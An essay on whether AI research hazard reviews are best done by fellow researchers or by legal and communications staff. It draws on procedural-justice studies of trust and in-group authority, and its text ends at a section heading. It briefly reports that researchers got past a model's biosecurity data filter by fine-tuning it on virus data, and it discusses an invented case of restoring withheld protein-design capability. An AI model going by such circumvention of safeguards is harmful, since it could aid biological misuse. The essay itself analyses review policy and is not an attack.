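# Who should judge whether AI research is too hazardous to publish: fellow researchers or legal and communications staff

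## What hazard review is, who carries it out, and the case for fellow researchers

Hazard review is a check, before publication, of whether research could help someone cause serious harm. Nuclear physicists, biologists and computer security researchers have long argued about such checks. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data, joined the debate late. Some AI organisations now check their own staff's papers, and the reviewers may be other researchers, lawyers, communications staff, specialists in the harm itself, or a mixture. The choice of reviewers matters to the authors, who are bound by the decision, and to the quality of the review, because reviewers learn much of what they know about a new method from the people who built it.

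One answer is to let fellow researchers judge. These are people who do the same kind of technical work as the author, whether or not they have the same employer. Authors will probably listen to them, but because these reviewers do similar work, they may also share the author's wish to see it published.

AI research needs hazard review because its methods are general. A program that writes fluent text will write propaganda as readily as product descriptions. In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) collected examples that include fake video, software that finds security holes, and a classifier that guesses sexual orientation from photographs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the underlying problem an "information hazard", the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Copying digital information costs almost nothing, and misuse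 takes less skill as other people turn a published method into ready-made software. No one can take back a release, and *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks relevant to biosecurity, includes this warning about open-weights models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and keep.

### What the review decides

A hazard review can end in four ways: the organisation publishes the paper, edits it, delays it or withholds it. Editing can reduce the hazard by limiting how much the paper gives away. Hagendorff's scale runs from a bare idea through pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data and a trained model up to a finished product, and each step up reduces the expertise needed for misuse. When Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm published Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players, they released only pseudocode because they thought the full code would do more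 harm than good to the poker world. OpenAI delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2, releasing four versions of increasing size between February and November 2019 and watching for misuse in between. An organisation can also limit who gets access, as *ABC-Bench* suggests for AI agents that can design DNA fragments or run laboratory robots.

All of these options except plain publication disadvantage the authors. Other scientists cannot easily replicate work they cannot read about, and research careers depend on publishing many papers.

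In scientific peer review, by contrast, a journal or conference asks other researchers whether a result is true, new and important enough to publish. A paper may do well on those tests because its method works, which is also what would make it dangerous. Some computer scientists have proposed that referees weigh harms too. Hagendorff sees gaps in that plan because companies do research without the usual academic publication process, and anyone can post a paper to a preprint server, a public archive with no thorough peer review. A paper may therefore already be public when a referee spots a hazard in it.

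A check for trade secrets is harder to tell apart from hazard review, because the two can produce the same decision. In spring 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former scientists at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that the company had tightened its vetting of papers (relayed in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Managers held some papers for up to six months and blocked others, including comparisons that put Google's Gemini models in a bad light, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. They also held back work on weaknesses in the models of a rival, OpenAI, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A paper that exposes a model's weakness might embarrass its maker, help a competitor or instruct an attacker. An author who is told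 only that the paper will be held for six months cannot tell which of these worried the reviewer. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a single four-level scale of disclosure for both information hazards and commercial confidentiality, but adds a procedure for adjudicating the hazards, which might at least let authors see which concern is behind a decision.

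Governments could do the reviewing instead. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk researchers submit results to a public authority before publication. This proposal has American precedents. The Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear weapons design information by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block publication of some patent applications. A reviewer inside a company has no such statute and depends on the employment contract and, for anything the contract cannot compel, on the author's cooperation.

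### The reviewers and what they protect

Fellow researchers differ from the other reviewers because their job is to produce research, not to protect anything, and they review on the side. They bring an understanding of the method, including the parts a paper glosses over, and usually some attachment to open publication.

A company's lawyers represent the company, and they look for breaches of contract or regulation and for sentences that a plaintiff could quote in court. Communications staff look after the organisation's reputation, and policy staff its relations with governments. Because they all act on the organisation's behalf, they can be grouped as legal and communications staff. Google's review of papers on "sensitive topics", for example, required researchers to consult such staff.

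Legal and communications staff also have reason to prevent harm. An organisation that contributes to a catastrophe can expect lawsuits and terrible press, so a good lawyer will often want what the public would want. The organisation's interests differ from the public's when a paper could cause grave harm that nobody could trace back to it, and when a paper is harmless but embarrassing.

Hazard specialists are experts in the field where the harm could occur, such as biosecurity or cryptography, and may never have trained a model. Their task is to protect the people who would be harmed. They already read some AI papers before publication. For example, staff of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the tasks, prompts and manuscript of *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a study of how well AI assistants operate protein-design software. A specialist may be independent of the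 author and the author's employer but still depend on both for access to the work.

### DeepMind's review committee

In practice, review committees combine researchers with other professionals. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) describes the committee that considered AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein. This Institutional Review Committee met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security experts, policy professionals "and more". The list does not explicitly include lawyers or communications staff. The Next Web (2023) listed the same professions and quoted Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, praising the mix.

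For AlphaFold, DeepMind also consulted more than 30 outsiders in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields. DeepMind had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions, but the outsiders persuaded it to include them with clear labels. It concluded from these conversations that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to do harm with proteins, because so many practical barriers remained. The committee endorsed open-source code and a free database, which had grown to over 200 million structures by 2022. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told TIME that the assessment had found benefits that "far outweigh any risks".

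This is the company's own account, and the authors could welcome the verdict, so AlphaFold is poor evidence on whether researchers would accept a refusal from such a body. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues mention that members sometimes suggest research "to change or slow", but give no example.

The committee's present state is uncertain. In March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page described a Responsibility and Safety Council, "our longstanding internal review group", under Ibrahim and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility. The council evaluates research, projects and collaborations, which is nearly the committee's 2022 remit, so it is probably the old committee under a new name, though the company does not say so there. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) covers two other bodies whose stated tasks do not include reviewing papers. One is a forum that approves model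 launches, and the other is a council of senior managers and board members that advises on long-term questions.

In August 2026, news outlets reported that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into its global affairs organisation. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) says this would bring the team closer to companywide lobbying and public policy. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, some members feared for their independence and their access to Gemini's developers, and the company turned down requests to transfer to research teams that were staying. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams together would strengthen their work. Blueprint for Free Speech's account does not mention the council,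 so the move does not establish that lobbyists now review papers. It does show that staff objected to the move before anyone had pointed to a decision it had affected.

### Correct judgements and accepted ones

Two questions are easy to run together here. Does the reviewer judge the hazard correctly? And do the researchers accept the judgement?

Researchers can accept a wrong decision from a panel of colleagues they admire. The panel may clear a paper because its members, like the research team, haven't thought about how a criminal would use it. Something similar happened in drug discovery, where researchers at one company found that small changes to their own algorithm made it propose toxic molecules such as the nerve agent VX. After decades of using computers to improve health, they wrote, as TIME reported, "We were naive in thinking about the potential misuse of our trade." They knew the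 technique thoroughly and no reviewer had misled them, but their whole field had overlooked the same risk.

Researchers can also reject a correct judgement. If a lawyer rightly stops a dangerous paper, the authors may still attribute the decision to worries about publicity, and next time they may describe their work more blandly or post it before review. Hagendorff cites a report that mathematicians, asked whether they would publish an algorithm that broke encryption, typically answered that they would post it at once: "It's my right to publish whatever mathematical work I do." The question stated the danger, so they were not answering out of ignorance.

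Whether a review decision was correct is much harder to measure than whether people accept it. If a paper is published and no harm follows, the reviewers may have judged well or been lucky. If they withhold it, nobody sees what would have happened. OpenAI reported "minimal evidence of misuse" during GPT-2's staged release, but Hagendorff doubts that its monitoring could have detected secret or future misuse. Acceptance can be studied with surveys and experiments, and psychologists have done so for decades in research on procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how a decision is made rather than of its outcome. There is therefore more evidence about which reviewers people accept than about which reviewers judge accurately, and it would be a mistake to treat the first as evidence of the second.

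### The argument for fellow researchers

The case for giving the job to fellow researchers rests on acceptance. It has four premises:

1. Researchers accept unwelcome decisions from reviewers whose motives they trust.
2. They trust the motives of fellow researchers more than those of legal and communications staff.
3. Acceptance brings candour and compliance.
4. These gains outweigh any loss of independence.

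Candour is how fully authors tell reviewers what they know about the hazards of their work. Independence is freedom from ties to the author, the employer or the research field that could bias a judgement.

The argument needs all four premises. If researchers care only about whether they get to publish, the reviewer's motives make no difference and premise 1 fails. Premise 2 is a claim about one profession at one time, and general psychology cannot settle it. Hagendorff gives a reason to treat it with care, citing polling in which most researchers disagreed that an editor should reject a paper because referees, who are fellow researchers, worried about the social acceptability of its findings. Social acceptability is a different concern from serious harm, and the respondents might have answered differently about a weapon, but researchers evidently do not accept every kind of objection from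 people who share their expertise.

In practice, the case for fellow researchers depends largely on whether authors are candid with them. Hagendorff writes that the likely side effect of risk assessment before publication is that scientists will play down risks in order to publish. A reviewer whom authors trust may hear about a failed safeguard or an alarming test result that was left out of the draft. But the public gains nothing if a friendly reviewer learns of these problems and approves the paper regardless. Premise 4 is therefore a separate claim, which compares the benefit of better information with a possible bias in using it. Evidence that researchers are fond of their colleagues does not settle that comparison.

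### An invented case: cheaper protein design

Suppose a team at an AI company wants to publish a method that makes a protein-design model much cheaper to adapt. Such models propose amino acid sequences that should fold into a chosen shape. In *Protein design, generative AI and biological security*, Brackmann, Reiners and colleagues (2026) review the models' risks and their uses, which include vaccines, antibodies and cleaner industrial chemistry. A model could propose a protein that acts like a known toxin but has a very different sequence. Companies that sell DNA might miss it, because their screening software mostly looks for similar sequences. Most design tools are already open to anyone, but making the protein still takes expertise and a laboratory.

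Fine-tuning a model means training it further on new data. Some developers leave hazardous data out of the original training, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes researchers who got past such a filter by fine-tuning a model on data from 110 viruses that infect humans. The method from the company's team would make fine-tuning cheaper for a hospital group designing an antibody and for anyone trying to restore the missing knowledge. The company could publish the whole paper, cut part of the training recipe, delay publication while other developers test their safeguards, or keep the method to itself.

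A fellow researcher would first notice whether the saving is real and which trick produces it. They could say which two paragraphs to cut, and might add that another group will find the same trick within the year. A reviewer from protein design may also know the responsible AI commitments that over 170 research leaders in the field signed in 2024, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*. A machine learning researcher who works on text may never have heard of them.

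The lawyer would check the original model's licence, then export controls, then the sentence where the authors concede that someone could misuse their method, because it proves the company knew of the risk. Communications staff would start imagining the news headline as soon as they read the title, and a policy colleague would ask which bills were before the legislature that month.

The hazard specialist would ask whether the method restores abilities that the model's developers deliberately left out, and whether the main obstacle for a would-be attacker is design or the laboratory work that follows. Answering the first question takes an experiment. The team may already have run it, but the specialist would have to rely on the team to say so.

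## Trustworthy motives: why people ask what a reviewer is trying to protect

If the company in the protein-design example withholds the paper, the team will find it hard to check the decision, because the reviewer may have relied on a legal opinion or on a conversation with a biosecurity expert that the team never heard. But the team can ask what the reviewer was trying to protect. Premise 1 of the case for fellow researchers is that the team will accept the refusal if it trusts the reviewer's motives.

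The social psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind gave motives a central place in their relational model of authority, published in 1992. The model starts from a dilemma. People gain from belonging to a group and letting its authorities decide things, but those authorities could neglect, exploit or exclude them. Tyler and Lind argue that people therefore treat the way an authority makes a decision as evidence of how they stand with the group. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), in *Procedural Context and Culture*, describe what people look for:

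- Trustworthy motives: the authority is willing to consider the person's needs and tries to decide fairly.
- Neutrality: the authority decides on a full, open and accurate assessment of the facts.
- Respect for standing: the authority treats the person with the dignity due to a full member of the group.

A reviewer could treat the protein team politely, read all the supplementary material, and then hold the paper because it would annoy an important customer. The team would have good reason to distrust the reviewer's motives, even though the review was polite and careful.

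Trusting someone's motives also differs from being able to predict what they will do. *Trust and Law-Abidingness* (Tyler, 2001) separates "calculative" trust, a forecast of behaviour, from "motive-based" trust, a belief that the other person is acting in good faith. People need the second kind when they depend on a doctor, judge or police officer whose work they cannot monitor. They may have no idea what the officer will do, yet expect the officer to try to do right. People acting in good faith can still cause bad results, and Tyler points out that corporate law does not hold directors liable for losses from decisions they made in good faith. An author might be certain that a company lawyer will strike out the sentence admitting that criminals could misuse the method, but that would be no reason to trust the lawyer.

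Lind and colleagues found that motives matter more when a third party has power over the result. They asked 729 students in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong to recall a recent quarrel, and in a second study American and Japanese students rated ways of settling an imaginary one. In both studies, trust in the other person's benevolence correlated more strongly with judgements of fairness when a third party stepped in than when the two sides settled things themselves. The researchers had expected this because a mediator or arbitrator takes power away from the disputants, who then worry about malicious or arbitrary treatment. A hazard reviewer has at least as much power over an author, although a student's quarrel over an unpaid debt is very different from a decision to withhold a paper.

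### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Researchers who say they don't trust a reviewer may mean several things. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions without being able to monitor or control them. It traces trust to three qualities that people see in the other party. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity is sticking to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable.

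Their example is an employee choosing a manager as a mentor. A manager who knows the profession and the company has the ability to help, and one who keeps promises and deals honourably with others has integrity. The employee may still hesitate to tell a manager with both qualities about a mistake, because a manager with no particular attachment to the employee might use the information for the company's benefit. A benevolent manager would try to protect the employee, but one who lacked ability might tell the wrong people and do serious damage.

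An author deciding how much to tell a hazard reviewer is in a similar position. If the protein team tells the reviewer about an alarming test result that the draft leaves out, it makes itself vulnerable. Mayer and colleagues mention a boss who "shoots the messenger" so predictably that people don't bring bad news.

Honesty is mostly a matter of integrity, and it is not enough to make a reviewer's motives trustworthy. A researcher may believe a lawyer who says openly "I am here to protect the company" and still object to that purpose. Mayer and colleagues note that someone devoted solely to profit would not count as having integrity unless the person deciding whether to trust them accepted that principle.

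Competence is separate from intentions, and people seem to give it less weight. The review *Universal dimensions of social cognition* concludes that people judge whether someone means well before they judge whether that person is capable, and that the first judgement influences their reaction more. *When does competence matter?* (Zheng et al., 2023) tested competence and character together using a modified trust game, in which one player decides how much to entrust to another. Across four experiments, the benefit of being competent depended on also having a good character.

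The reason authors distrust lawyers matters for the choice of reviewer. If it is only that lawyers cannot follow the mathematics, the company can give them a technical adviser, but that will not help much if authors think the lawyers are protecting the wrong thing.

Mayer and colleagues use "benevolence" to mean goodwill towards the person doing the trusting, who in hazard review is the author. A reviewer with only that goodwill would approve every paper, so trustworthy motives in hazard review have to mean a sincere attempt to do right by everyone affected, including people whom a published method could injure. Authors may not draw this distinction when they say they trust a colleague, and most of the research below is about people judging how an authority treated them.

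### Do people accept refusals from authorities they trust?

Tyler, Lind and Huo (2000) observe in *Cultural Values and Authority Relations* that people who settle disputes can seldom give everyone what they want. Hazard reviewers also have to refuse some papers, so the useful evidence for premise 1 is about people who received unfavorable decisions.

In a chapter of *Trust in organizations* (1996), Tyler and Peter Degoey discussed how beliefs about an authority's motives influence people's willingness to accept its decisions. Tyler cites the chapter as evidence that people's trust in an authority's motives is linked to how they rate its procedures. Tyler and Yuen Huo (2002) later measured the link between motives and acceptance by surveying Californians about their encounters with police and courts. MacCoun's review of the field, *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005), reports their results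 as standardised coefficients, which show how strongly each factor predicts acceptance when the others are held constant. The coefficient was 0.46 for trustworthiness, 0.32 for fair treatment and 0.09 for the fairness of the outcome.

These numbers support premise 1, but the same survey found much weaker relationships with compliance: 0.12 for trustworthiness, 0.06 for fair treatment and 0.07 for outcome fairness. Tyler and Huo attribute this to fear of punishment, which can make people comply whether or not they accept a decision. An AI company can likewise use employment contracts to hold authors to a refusal, so acceptance may matter more for candour than for compliance, though the survey did not measure candour.

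Brockner et al. (1997), in *When Trust Matters*, looked more directly at unwelcome decisions. In three field studies in very different settings, they examined how employees' trust in the authorities at work related to their support for those authorities. Trust and support were more strongly related when employees saw a decision's outcome as unfavourable. The same pattern would make sense in hazard review, since an author whose paper is published unchanged has little reason to wonder about the reviewer's motives.

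The analysis by Brockner's team also suggests why a fair process softens bad news. Fair procedures had seemed to matter more when outcomes were poor, but when the team added trust to the statistical model, the apparent effect of procedures disappeared and the effect of trust remained. Employees seem to have taken fair treatment as a sign that they could trust management, and this trust made the bad outcome easier to bear.

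All of these results are correlations. Employees who trust their boss may be more likely to support the boss's decisions, but employees who have accepted a decision may also come to think better of the boss. Temperament could produce both the trust and the support. *In the eyes of the beholder?* (Bianchi and Brockner, 2012) reports three studies in which generally trusting people saw more fairness around them. Some survey researchers have reduced the problem by interviewing the same people more than once. MacCoun also cites experiments in which changing a procedure changed people's intention to comply, including one on mental health professionals' reactions to malpractice verdicts. Those experiments show that procedures have an effect, but they are less informative about motives.

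The people in these studies were mainly students, litigants, employees and members of the public, and none of the studies asked scientists about a paper that a reviewer had refused. The closest evidence comes from other professionals. MacCoun and colleagues found that attorneys in New Jersey arbitration hearings, like their clients, judged the fairness of a hearing more by how they were treated than by the money. In a study of tax audits, accountants and other representatives cared about dignity much as taxpayers did, but the result mattered more to them than to their clients. Experts evidently still care how an authority treats them, though good treatment may do less to reconcile them to an unfavorable decision.

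### Trust, process and outcome together

*An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reviewed 45 independent samples and found that people usually react worst when a bad outcome follows an unfair process. Either a good outcome or a fair process is enough to prevent that reaction. Other studies had instead found that people react especially well when they get a good outcome from a fair process, and that either one alone does little.

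Bianchi, Brockner and colleagues (2015), in *Trust in decision-making authorities dictates the form of the interactive relationship*, proposed that people's trust in an authority determines how process and outcome combine to shape their view of it, and found support for this in three studies. People expect good treatment from an authority they trust, and they keep a favourable view of it unless both the process and the outcome disappoint them. They expect bad treatment from an authority they distrust, and they change their minds only if the process is fair and the outcome is good.

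The table applies the two patterns to hazard review. Its numbers are invented and represent an author's support for the reviewer on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Process | Trusted reviewer, paper refused | Trusted reviewer, paper approved | Distrusted reviewer, paper refused | Distrusted reviewer, paper approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 7 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Unfair | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |

When a trusted reviewer refuses a paper, a fair process raises the author's support from 2 to 7. When a distrusted reviewer refuses it, a fair process raises support only from 2 to 3, because the author still sees a hostile answer from a hostile reviewer. For approved papers, fairness matters more when the reviewer is distrusted. Carelessness loses a trusted reviewer only one point, but a distrusted reviewer who approves a paper must also be fair to win the author over.

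An earlier manuscript of the work, *Trust in Decision-Making Authorities Dictates the Form of the Interactive Relationship*, includes an experiment that shows how large these effects can be. The researchers asked 247 adults to imagine applying for a desirable job. Some read that the human resources manager was conscientious, kept promises and cared about choosing the right person, and others read the opposite. They then learned whether they had got the job and whether the decision had drawn on all nine parts of the selection process or only one, and rated the organisation's attractiveness on a seven-point scale.

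A fair process raised the average rating after a rejection from 2.90 to 4.94 when the manager was trustworthy, but only from 2.97 to 3.15 when the manager was untrustworthy. After an offer, it raised the average from 5.25 to 6.00 with the trustworthy manager and from 4.02 to 5.03 with the untrustworthy one.

The evidence for the low-trust pattern is weaker. Within that group, the statistical test for an interaction between process and outcome was not significant, although the fair offer scored higher than every other combination. The outcome was also the strongest single influence in the experiment, accounting for about 17% of the variation in ratings, compared with 8% for trust and 7% for fairness. People imagining a job rejection also have much less at stake than a researcher who has spent a year on a paper.

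If the results carry over, though, premise 1 holds only when the reviewer also judges the paper fairly. When the trustworthy manager rejected applicants unfairly, ignoring eight-ninths of the evidence, they rated the organisation at 2.90, no better than the 2.97 from those the untrustworthy manager rejected unfairly. A fellow researcher who refuses a paper after reading only the abstract could expect a similar reaction. Participants also rated the supposedly trustworthy manager as less trustworthy after an unfair rejection (3.62) than after a fair one (5.38).

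Distrusted reviewers may gain little trust by rejecting a paper fairly. The untrustworthy manager's rating for trustworthiness was 2.43 after an unfair rejection, 2.75 after a fair one and 4.11 after a fair offer. Brockner and Bianchi (2012), in *Breaking the vicious cycle of low trust in decision-making authorities*, likewise suggest that distrusted authorities improve their position by combining fair processes with favourable outcomes. This is sensible advice for a manager deciding on pay or promotion, but a hazard reviewer who followed it would approve papers to be liked, and some of those papers might be dangerous.

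Timing may matter too. The 1997 studies treat trust as a conclusion people draw from fair treatment, and the later ones treat it as an expectation people bring with them. The manuscript suggests that both can be right. Several of the earlier studies took place during layoffs or relocations, when employees may have been reconsidering whether to trust management. Researchers may be similarly open to persuasion when their company has just set up a review committee or moved one to another department, but they may have settled views about a committee that has been refusing papers for years.

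### A sincere lawyer and a jealous colleague

Suppose a company lawyer reads the protein paper and recommends withholding it because she fears it will help someone make a toxin, not because she is worried about lawsuits. The authors can't know this, and they know the company pays her. Since the research measures how motives appear to the people affected, she would score badly on trustworthy motives despite having excellent ones. Like the distrusted manager, she might run a scrupulous review and find that it hardly helps when she recommends against publishing.

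To persuade authors who doubt her motives, a company lawyer would probably need to show them a decision that a lawyer protecting the company would not have made. Mayer and colleagues describe early research at Yale that assessed a speaker's trustworthiness by whether the speaker had a motive to lie. By that standard, a lawyer gains credibility by clearing a paper that is harmless but embarrassing to her employer. Authors can only be persuaded by such decisions if they hear about them, so a lawyer who keeps her advice confidential, as lawyers generally do, withholds the best evidence that she isn't just protecting the company.

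Suppose the reviewer is a fellow researcher whose own team is working on a competing method. He recommends a six-month delay, citing the risk of misuse. His comments are expert and courteous, and the authors like him and accept the delay without complaint. By any measure of acceptance, the review is a success. The reviewer has ability and seems benevolent, but he lacks integrity, and the authors cannot tell that from the review.

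In one experiment in *How do people react to negative procedures?* (2005), participants learned that the experimenter was biased in favour of someone else. They reacted worst to this when the experimenter had also denied them a chance to give their opinion. When they had been able to speak, the bias did not have this effect. A jealous reviewer who listens patiently to researchers' objections may therefore avoid much of their anger, even after they learn that he was protecting his own project.

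The two cases show that authors can trust a reviewer's motives too much or too little. Sharing a profession may be one reason, because people often judge someone's motives by the group they belong to. An organisation that chose reviewers only by how much authors trusted them would choose the jealous colleague over the sincere lawyer.

### Winning acceptance for bad decisions

MacCoun warns more generally that if people care so much about being heard and respected, authorities can give them a respectful hearing instead of a good decision. He connects this danger to "false consciousness", the Marxist idea that institutions keep people from seeing how badly those institutions serve them.

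His best evidence is an experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990), in which an experimenter set students' workloads. One group had no say. A second group gave their views on a tentative and demanding workload, and the experimenter then made it lighter. The experimenter told a third group that the decision was final but that their comments were welcome, then listened and calmly repeated the original decision. Although these students could not change anything, they rated the procedure as fairer and felt more in control than the students who had not spoken.

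MacCoun also tells of a judge who held a settlement conference that produced a deal both sides' lawyers liked. The plaintiff's lawyer warned that his client wanted her day in court, so the judge put on his robe, took her into an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair. She then agreed to the settlement. An AI company could do something similar by letting its lawyers decide whether to publish a paper and then sending a well-liked researcher to discuss it with the authors.

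Neal, Shockley and Schilke (2016), in *The “Dark Side” of Institutional Trust*, take the objection further. An institution can earn trust by being competent, fair and open about how it works, but it can also produce trust with cues such as robes, flags and a confident manner, which reveal little about its conduct. They argue that trust serves people well only when it matches how trustworthy the institution is, and cite evidence that people with little power tend to trust too much. If so, a junior researcher who depends on the company may be easier to placate than a famous one with other job offers.

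One reply from defenders of procedural justice research is that people value a respectful hearing for its own sake, so a person who gets one has received something real. Tyler, Huo and Lind found that people prefer the procedure most likely to get them what they want before a decision, but afterwards judge the procedure by how well they were treated. Tyler and his colleagues consider the later judgement better informed because it comes from experience. MacCoun is less sure, because people who cannot change a decision may talk themselves into liking how it was made.

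Another reply is that the process matters less to people who have strong moral convictions about the right result, as the psychologist Linda Skitka found. In her research, participants with independent evidence that a defendant was innocent considered a conviction unfair no matter how well the court had conducted the trial. This tendency protects people against manipulation, but it also counts against premise 1, because a reviewer with impeccable motives might not persuade the mathematicians who claimed a right to publish a code-breaking algorithm.

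Tyler also maintains that his research describes when people defer to authorities, not whether they should. That is a fair defence of the research, but it does not help a company that wants to use the findings. In hazard review, manipulated authors are only part of the problem. When a reviewer wrongly approves a paper, the authors are pleased, and the people it may harm took no part in the procedure and never gave an opinion of it.

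MacCoun proposes comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it does. A company could count how often authors' comments changed a review decision and tell its researchers the result. If comments never changed a decision, the researchers would know that the meetings were only a courtesy. A high number would be harder to interpret, because authors can talk a reviewer out of a justified refusal as well as a mistaken one.

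## In-group authority: when a reviewer counts as a fellow member

The authors who trusted the jealous colleague and doubted the sincere lawyer did not know what either reviewer was thinking. They may have trusted him only because he was a machine learning researcher and she was not. Premise 2 of the case for fellow researchers is that researchers in general trust the motives of other researchers more than those of legal and communications staff.

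Psychologists call a decision-maker an in-group authority when the person under review identifies with a group and sees the decision-maker as a member of it. Identifying with a group takes more than formal membership, so an engineer who has worked at a company for ten years may not identify with it. Researchers measure identification by asking people whether they are proud to belong to the group and whether praise for other members feels like a personal compliment.

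### The group-value model

Lind and Tyler proposed the group-value model in 1988, and their relational model of authority grew out of it. According to the group-value model, as described by Smith, Tyler and colleagues (1998) in *The Self-Relevant Implications of the Group-Value Model*, people draw part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to and from their standing within them. In both models, people judge that standing by how the group's representatives treat them. They take honest and polite treatment as a sign that the group values them, and rude or biased treatment as a sign that they are marginal. They learn nothing about their standing in their own group from the rudeness of someone outside it.

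An older theory holds that people want fair treatment because it usually gets them what they want eventually. If so, the authority's group shouldn't matter much, since a careless judge threatens anyone's interests. Under the group-value model it matters a great deal, so researchers can compare the two theories by changing only the authority's group.

Under this model, authors would accept a careful refusal in hazard review more easily from an insider than from an outsider, because the care itself reassures them. A careless refusal would also do more damage coming from an insider. Authors would learn less from an outsider's manners, so they would give more weight to whether the paper was approved.

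### Berkeley students and the rival university

Smith and colleagues ran two experiments and a survey. In the first experiment, 117 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley took a video test of how well they read other people, and a graduate student marked it. Half of them believed she and the professor in charge were from Berkeley. The others believed both were from Stanford, Berkeley's rival, and saw her on the video in a Stanford sweatshirt. She either marked the whole answer sheet and offered to discuss it afterwards, or said "I don't have time for this" and looked at only three of the fifteen questions. The researchers assigned the scores, 97% or 43%, at random. The grader did not know which university each student thought she came from, so she could not favour either group.

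The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they felt others respected and admired them. With a Berkeley grader, they averaged 5.36 after careful marking and 4.64 after careless marking. With a Stanford grader, the averages were 4.70 and 4.96, a difference small enough to be chance.

The second experiment made the bad treatment more personal. Another 129 students did office tasks on computers that froze at intervals, and could message a supervisor to explain the lost time. The supervisor, supposedly from Berkeley or Stanford, either thanked them for their input or said he had decided not to read their messages. He also gave them more or fewer bonus points than average, and the points counted towards a $100 lottery.

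Among students who received few points, those with a Berkeley supervisor felt more respected after polite messages (5.85) than after rude ones (5.25). Those with a Stanford supervisor felt more respected after rude messages (6.30) than after polite ones (5.41). Smith and colleagues tentatively suggest that people can attribute an outsider's rudeness to prejudice and rely instead on their own group's good opinion of them. When students received many points, neither the supervisor's manners nor his university made a significant difference.

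The survey asked 321 Berkeley students about a recent conflict with a professor or staff member. Students who identified closely with the university felt more respected by its members when the person had treated them well. Those who identified less closely felt more respected when the person had treated them badly. This second result is odd, but it matches the second experiment.

These results support the middle of the model better than its end, where respect should feed into self-esteem. Neither experiment found that the grader's or supervisor's group changed the effect of treatment on self-esteem. Unexpectedly, good points in the second experiment raised self-esteem when they came from a Berkeley supervisor (5.80, against 5.15 for bad points) but had no significant effect when they came from a Stanford one. Smith and colleagues think the students may have read the points as a sign of what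 the supervisor thought of them. Similarly, if an admired colleague holds back a paper, its author may wonder whether the colleague thinks the work is irresponsible, whereas the author can blame a lawyer's refusal on the lawyer's job.

Nor did the experiments ask whether students accepted a decision. They measured how respected people felt, and the model assumes that acceptance follows.

### Supervisors of another ethnicity

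Surveys of employees come closer to measuring acceptance. *Leadership and the management of conflicts in diverse groups* (Huo, Molina and colleagues, 2005) summarises survey research on how workers responded to their supervisors' decisions. Fair treatment was more strongly related to acceptance when the supervisor shared the worker's ethnicity. When the supervisor was from another ethnic group, workers' reactions depended more on whether the decision favoured them.

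This looks discouraging for a lawyer on a review committee, who can control how fairly she reviews a paper but not whether the paper is dangerous.

But people belong to several groups at once. In *Superordinate Identification, Subgroup Identification, and Justice Concerns* (1996), Huo, Smith and colleagues asked whether belonging to the same organisation could make up for belonging to different ethnic groups. They mailed questionnaires to members of four ethnically based work unions at a public-sector organisation and analysed 221 conflicts between an employee and a supervisor of a different ethnicity. They also asked how strongly employees identified with the organisation and with their own ethnic group.

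The table gives the weight (standardised coefficient) of treatment and of outcome in predicting whether employees accepted the decision.

| Employees identified strongly with | Number of employees | Weight of treatment | Weight of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation only | 35 | 0.50 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| The organisation and their ethnic group | 73 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Their ethnic group only | 62 | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.71 |

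Employees who cared about the organisation responded mainly to how the supervisor treated them, whether or not they also felt strongly about their ethnic group. Employees attached only to their ethnic group responded strongly to the outcome and hardly at all to how they were treated.

Only 29% of the people who received the questionnaire returned it, and the groups are small. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of cause is uncertain, because fair treatment may make people loyal to an organisation.

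*Procedural Justice and Social Regulation Across Group Boundaries* (Huo, 2003) found the same pattern, though weaker, in a larger survey covering 1,083 encounters between Californians and police officers or court officials of another ethnicity. People who identified more strongly with America gave more weight to their treatment and less to the outcome, while attachment to their own ethnic group made no significant difference. Treatment mattered to both strong and weak identifiers. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, the weights were about 0.48 for treatment and 0.09 for outcome among people who identified strongly with the country, and about 0.34 and 0.30 among those who identified weakly. Identification is a poor guide to how any one person will react, because it explained only a further 0.7% of the variation in acceptance, beyond the 31% explained by the other factors.

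### A field, a team and a company

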